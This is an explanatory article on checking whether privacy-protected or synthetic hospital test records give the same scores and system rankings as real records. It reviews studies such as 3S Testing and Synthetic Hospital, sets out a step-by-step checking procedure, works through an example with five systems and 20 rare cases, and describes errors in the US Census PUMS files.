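Synthetic ranking agreement is the share of pairs of systems that rank in the same order on the synthetic and real data. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0.5 if the synthetic order is random. A hospital whose systems are already trained can skip the training step and score each system on both sets.

A protected test set can rank systems correctly even when their scores are wrong. Suppose the hospital protects a yes-or-no diagnosis by flipping 10% of the answers at random. A system that was right 100% of the time now scores 90%, and one that was right 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The better system still ranks first. For this reason, Jordon and colleagues argue that a data holder who only needs the correct ranking may be able to add more noise, and so give more privacy.

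The argument fails for rare cases. If the hospital flips 10% of the diagnoses among its 20,000 admissions, about 18 of the 20 patients with the rare condition keep the correct label, and about 1,998 other patients wrongly receive it. A perfect system would appear to detect 18 of 2,016 cases, or 0.9%. The overall order would stay the same, but the test would be useless for the rare condition.

Studies outside medicine have also found that the ranking of systems carries over from synthetic to real data better than their scores do. Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, tested methods for cataloguing documents on 62,899 texts written by language models, then on real book passages and catalogue records. The methods ranked similarly on both, but their scores did not carry over. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025), search engines generally scored higher on synthetic queries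 than on real ones, with moderate to high agreement between the two rankings. Systems built on GPT models often gained the most, and GPT-4 had written some of the synthetic queries. A hospital that uses a language model to write or rewrite its records should therefore check whether systems built on the same model have an advantage.

### Synthetic cases for groups too small to score

Some researchers have proposed using synthetic cases to improve on real ones. If a test set has only 20 patients of some kind, a generator could produce thousands more. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) proposes one such method, 3S Testing.

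1. They train a generator on the real test set.
2. They ask it for enough synthetic cases to make every group as large as the largest one.
3. They score the model on the synthetic cases.

To check whether a protected test set gives the same scores as the real records, researchers set aside a much larger set of real records and treated the model's score on it as the true score. For example, they set aside 19,600 records to check a test set of 2,100. They did this for five medical and financial datasets, with ten different test sets for each.

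For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the synthetic estimates were off by 11.9 points on average and those from the real test set by 20.3. The comparison covered only groups with at least 100 records. With 100 test records from a group, chance would cause an average error of at most about four points. So the 100 records were probably counted in a larger set, or something besides chance made the real estimates worse.

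A separate check on five racial groups is clearer. The last column of the table shows the typical error calculated for the real records alone, assuming a test set of 2,100 and a model that is right 85% of the time.

| Group's share of the data | Records in the test set | Error of the synthetic estimate (points) | Expected error of the real records (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | about 1,800 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
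| 9% | about 190 | 17.6 | 2.1 |
| 3% | about 60 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| 1% | about 20 | 1.1 | 6.2 |
| 1% | about 20 | 1.0 | 6.2 |

The synthetic cases did best where real ones were scarcest. But the estimate for the second-largest group was badly wrong, which could not have been known without the large reference set. Two other generators were off by 16 to 38 points for every group.

The generator learns how characteristics relate to each other in the whole dataset and applies those relationships to the few members of a small group it has seen, so it adds no new facts about that group. This is reasonable if the group mostly resembles the others, as it may when the task is to predict income from education and working hours. It is much less reasonable for a 19-year-old with a disease of old age and no fever, because other patients' records don't show what such a case looks like.

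Van Breugel and colleagues found that their estimates were still close to the truth for groups with fewer than ten real cases, but the uncertainty ranges were 10 to 20 points wide, and they advise collecting more data. Even those ranges may be too narrow for rare diseases, because they come from comparing the results of several generators that were all trained on the same few patients. If all of those patients had a fever, the generators would be unlikely to produce a patient without one.

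#### Tests since 2025

Ibrahim and colleagues applied the idea to intensive care patients in 32 groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. For each group, they compared a small real sample and a large synthetic one with a larger set of real patients. When predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, the small real samples were off by 0.142 on average and the synthetic ones by 0.081. Synthetic samples from the best generator were more accurate than the small real samples in 72% to 84% of groups, depending on the task.

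These results are weaker than they look because the team trained the generator on all the records in the comparison, including the ones it then used as the truth. A hospital with only a small sample could not do this. Also, the reported shares of groups are all multiples of 4%, which fits 25 groups better than 32, so the team probably could not score the smallest groups.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) found a limit to the benefit in a later study of chest scans, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*. They used a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

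| Real images in the group | Error of the small real test | Error of the synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

Each patient in the small test contributed about 90 images, so 1,500 images come from only about 17 patients. With more patients than that, the real records were better than the synthetic images. The generator had again trained on part of the reference set, probably about 70% of it. The model's scores on the synthetic images ranked the groups correctly from best to worst, but the team could score only seven of the ten groups. The team did not test whether synthetic images rank different models correctly, which a hospital needs to know when choosing a system.

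The earlier study by van Breugel and colleagues tested this once. They trained a generator on American prostate cancer patients, gave it a few basic facts about British patients, such as their age distribution, and used it to predict how several models would perform in Britain. The models ranked in the same order on the synthetic patients as on real British patients, but not on the American test data.

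### Charts that look real

Some test makers ask doctors whether the records look genuine. For *Synthetic Hospital*, Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built 1,268 artificial patients from practice questions for US medical exams and other teaching material. Ten physicians each reviewed five of these charts and five real ones from MIMIC-IV, without knowing which was which. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With 100 judgements, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 63%.

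Before the physicians compared the charts, the team converted the real ones to the same format as the artificial ones and removed sections that only one kind contained. This sensibly kept formatting from revealing which charts were real, but it also meant that the physicians did not see the real charts as a hospital stores them.

Even a perfect result would not show that systems would score the same on real records. A physician who reads one chart can judge whether such a patient could exist, but not whether the whole collection has the right share of difficult patients. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may under-represent rare and unusual illness, and that they did not deliberately include missing data, contradictions or charting errors. They wanted plausible cases with known answers, which real charts often lack, and did not try to reproduce a hospital's population. They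 did not compare systems' scores on their cases with scores on real ones.

Edits meant to make records more realistic can also move them further from real ones. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (Bazgir, Nasir and colleagues, 2026) examines a test of care gaps, which are recommended checks that a patient has missed, such as a yearly blood sugar test. The patients came from Synthea, the simulator described earlier. The team made two revised versions by filling in missing evidence and varying the wording, and a deliberately unrealistic version with much more evidence but the original repetitive wording.

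| Version | Evidence missing | Patients with no usable entry | Average distance from real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.4% | 38.9% | 9.7 |
| Two revised versions | 72.2% | 3.1% | 30.7 |
| Deliberately unrealistic | 59.4% | 0.04% | not measured |
| Real patients | 67.0% | 30.5% | 0 |

All four test versions passed the existing quality check, including the deliberately unrealistic one, so the check could not detect a bad test set. The revisions also overcorrected, leaving only 3% of patients with no usable entry, compared with almost a third of the real patients. The team counted repetitive wording as unrealistic, but by its own measure the real data were as repetitive as the original version. Bazgir and colleagues conclude that realism and closeness to a real population need separate measures. For a hospital, closeness to its own patients matters more than realism.

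### A procedure for the hospital

1. Before protecting the records, write down which scores the protected set has to reproduce and how large a difference is acceptable.
2. Choose at least five systems that work in different ways. Several versions of one system tend to succeed or fail together, so they add little information.
3. Score every system on both sets inside the secure enclave that holds the real records.
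4. Compare the scores and the order of the systems overall, for each group of patients, and for the rare condition.
5. Count how many rare cases survived the protection, and how many kept the details that made them difficult.
6. Compare totals, such as the number of patients of each age and sex, with figures the hospital has already published.
7. Make a deliberately bad protected set and run the same checks on it. If it passes, the checks are too weak.
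8. Publish the results with a description of the protection and its settings.

### Five systems and 20 rare cases

Suppose the hospital replaces its 20,000 admissions with synthetic ones, including 20 patients with the rare condition, and scores five invented systems on both sets.

| System | Overall, real | Overall, synthetic | Rare cases detected, real | Rare cases detected, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
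| A | 95.0% | 96.1% | 15 | 19 |
| B | 94.2% | 95.4% | 17 | 16 |
| C | 93.1% | 94.5% | 13 | 17 |
| D | 91.8% | 93.0% | 16 | 14 |
| E | 90.4% | 91.9% | 11 | 15 |

The overall scores are slightly too high on the synthetic set, but the order is the same, so ranking agreement is 1. On the rare cases, the order changes from B, D, A, C, E on the real records to A, C, B, E, D on the synthetic set. Five of the ten pairs swap, so agreement is 0.5, about what a random order would give. A buyer who relied on the synthetic set would choose A over B and rank D last, although D is second best on the real patients.

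With only 20 patients, some of this could be luck. Suppose the synthetic patients were as good as 20 more real patients, the systems made their mistakes independently, and each system's score on the real patients were its true detection rate. Then D and A, which are one patient apart, would have a 28% chance of changing places, and B and E, which are six apart, would have a 1% chance. Across all ten pairs, the average would be 1.4 reversals and 0.8 ties. Five reversals would be unusual under these assumptions, so the hospital would have reason to suspect the generator.

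But chance also affects the scores on the real records. Five equally good systems would have scores spread at least this widely about one time in five. If these systems were equally good, their order would be random on both sets, and 4.3 pairs would change places on average. Chance could therefore explain anywhere from one or two of the five reversals to nearly all of them, and 20 patients are too few to tell how many.

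The hospital should repeat the comparison with all 200 of its real cases and at least 200 synthetic ones. With 20 cases, there is a 16% chance that a system with a true detection rate of 75% would outscore one with a true rate of 85%. With 200 cases, the chance is less than 1%.

Coarsened or scrubbed records are easier to check because they describe the same patients as the originals, so the hospital can compare a system's answers on both versions of each record. If a system misses a patient only after the hospital has replaced her age of 19 with "under 50", the change probably caused the miss. The hospital should also run each system twice on the original record, since many language models give different answers when asked the same question again.

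### A census file with the wrong ages

Comparing records with published totals takes little work, and it once uncovered a serious mistake. *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files* (Alexander, Davern and Stevenson, 2010) examined the samples of individual records that the US government publishes for researchers. For people aged 65 and over, estimates of the number of men and women of a given age differed from the published tables by up to 15%. The faulty files came from the 2000 Census, the American Community Survey for 2003 to 2006, and the Current Population Survey for 2004 to 2009.

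The cause was a privacy protection that officials had applied incorrectly. Alexander and colleagues found that it also made people near retirement look less likely to be in the labour force than they were, and older people more likely. Anyone who used the files to test a model that predicts whether an older person works would have scored it against wrong ages.

The comparison worked because the published tables did not contain the same fault. It would not reveal the fault if the hospital made the tables from the protected records, as the Census Bureau did in 2020, so the hospital should use totals calculated from the original charts. It should also compare single years of age, since errors at neighbouring ages can cancel out in a wide age band.

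### Reporting the protection and the results

The hospital should publish any ε, the number of rare cases it withheld, and the settings specific to its method. If it coarsened or suppressed details, it should say which ones and give its value of k. If it made synthetic records, it should name the generator, describe the records used to fit it, and say which cases a doctor wrote by hand. It should not publish the random numbers it used to generate noise, because anyone who had them could subtract the noise.

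The results of the check are computed from real patients' records, so they can also reveal information about those patients. If the hospital protects the five systems' real detection counts with a total ε of 1, each count gets an ε of 0.2, and the typical noise is about seven cases. With 20 patients, that noise is larger than the difference between the best and worst systems. The hospital could instead publish a noisy answer to one question, such as whether every system's scores on the rare cases differed by no more than ten points between the two sets. With 200 patients, it could publish all five noisy counts, because seven cases would change each detection rate by only about 3.5 points.
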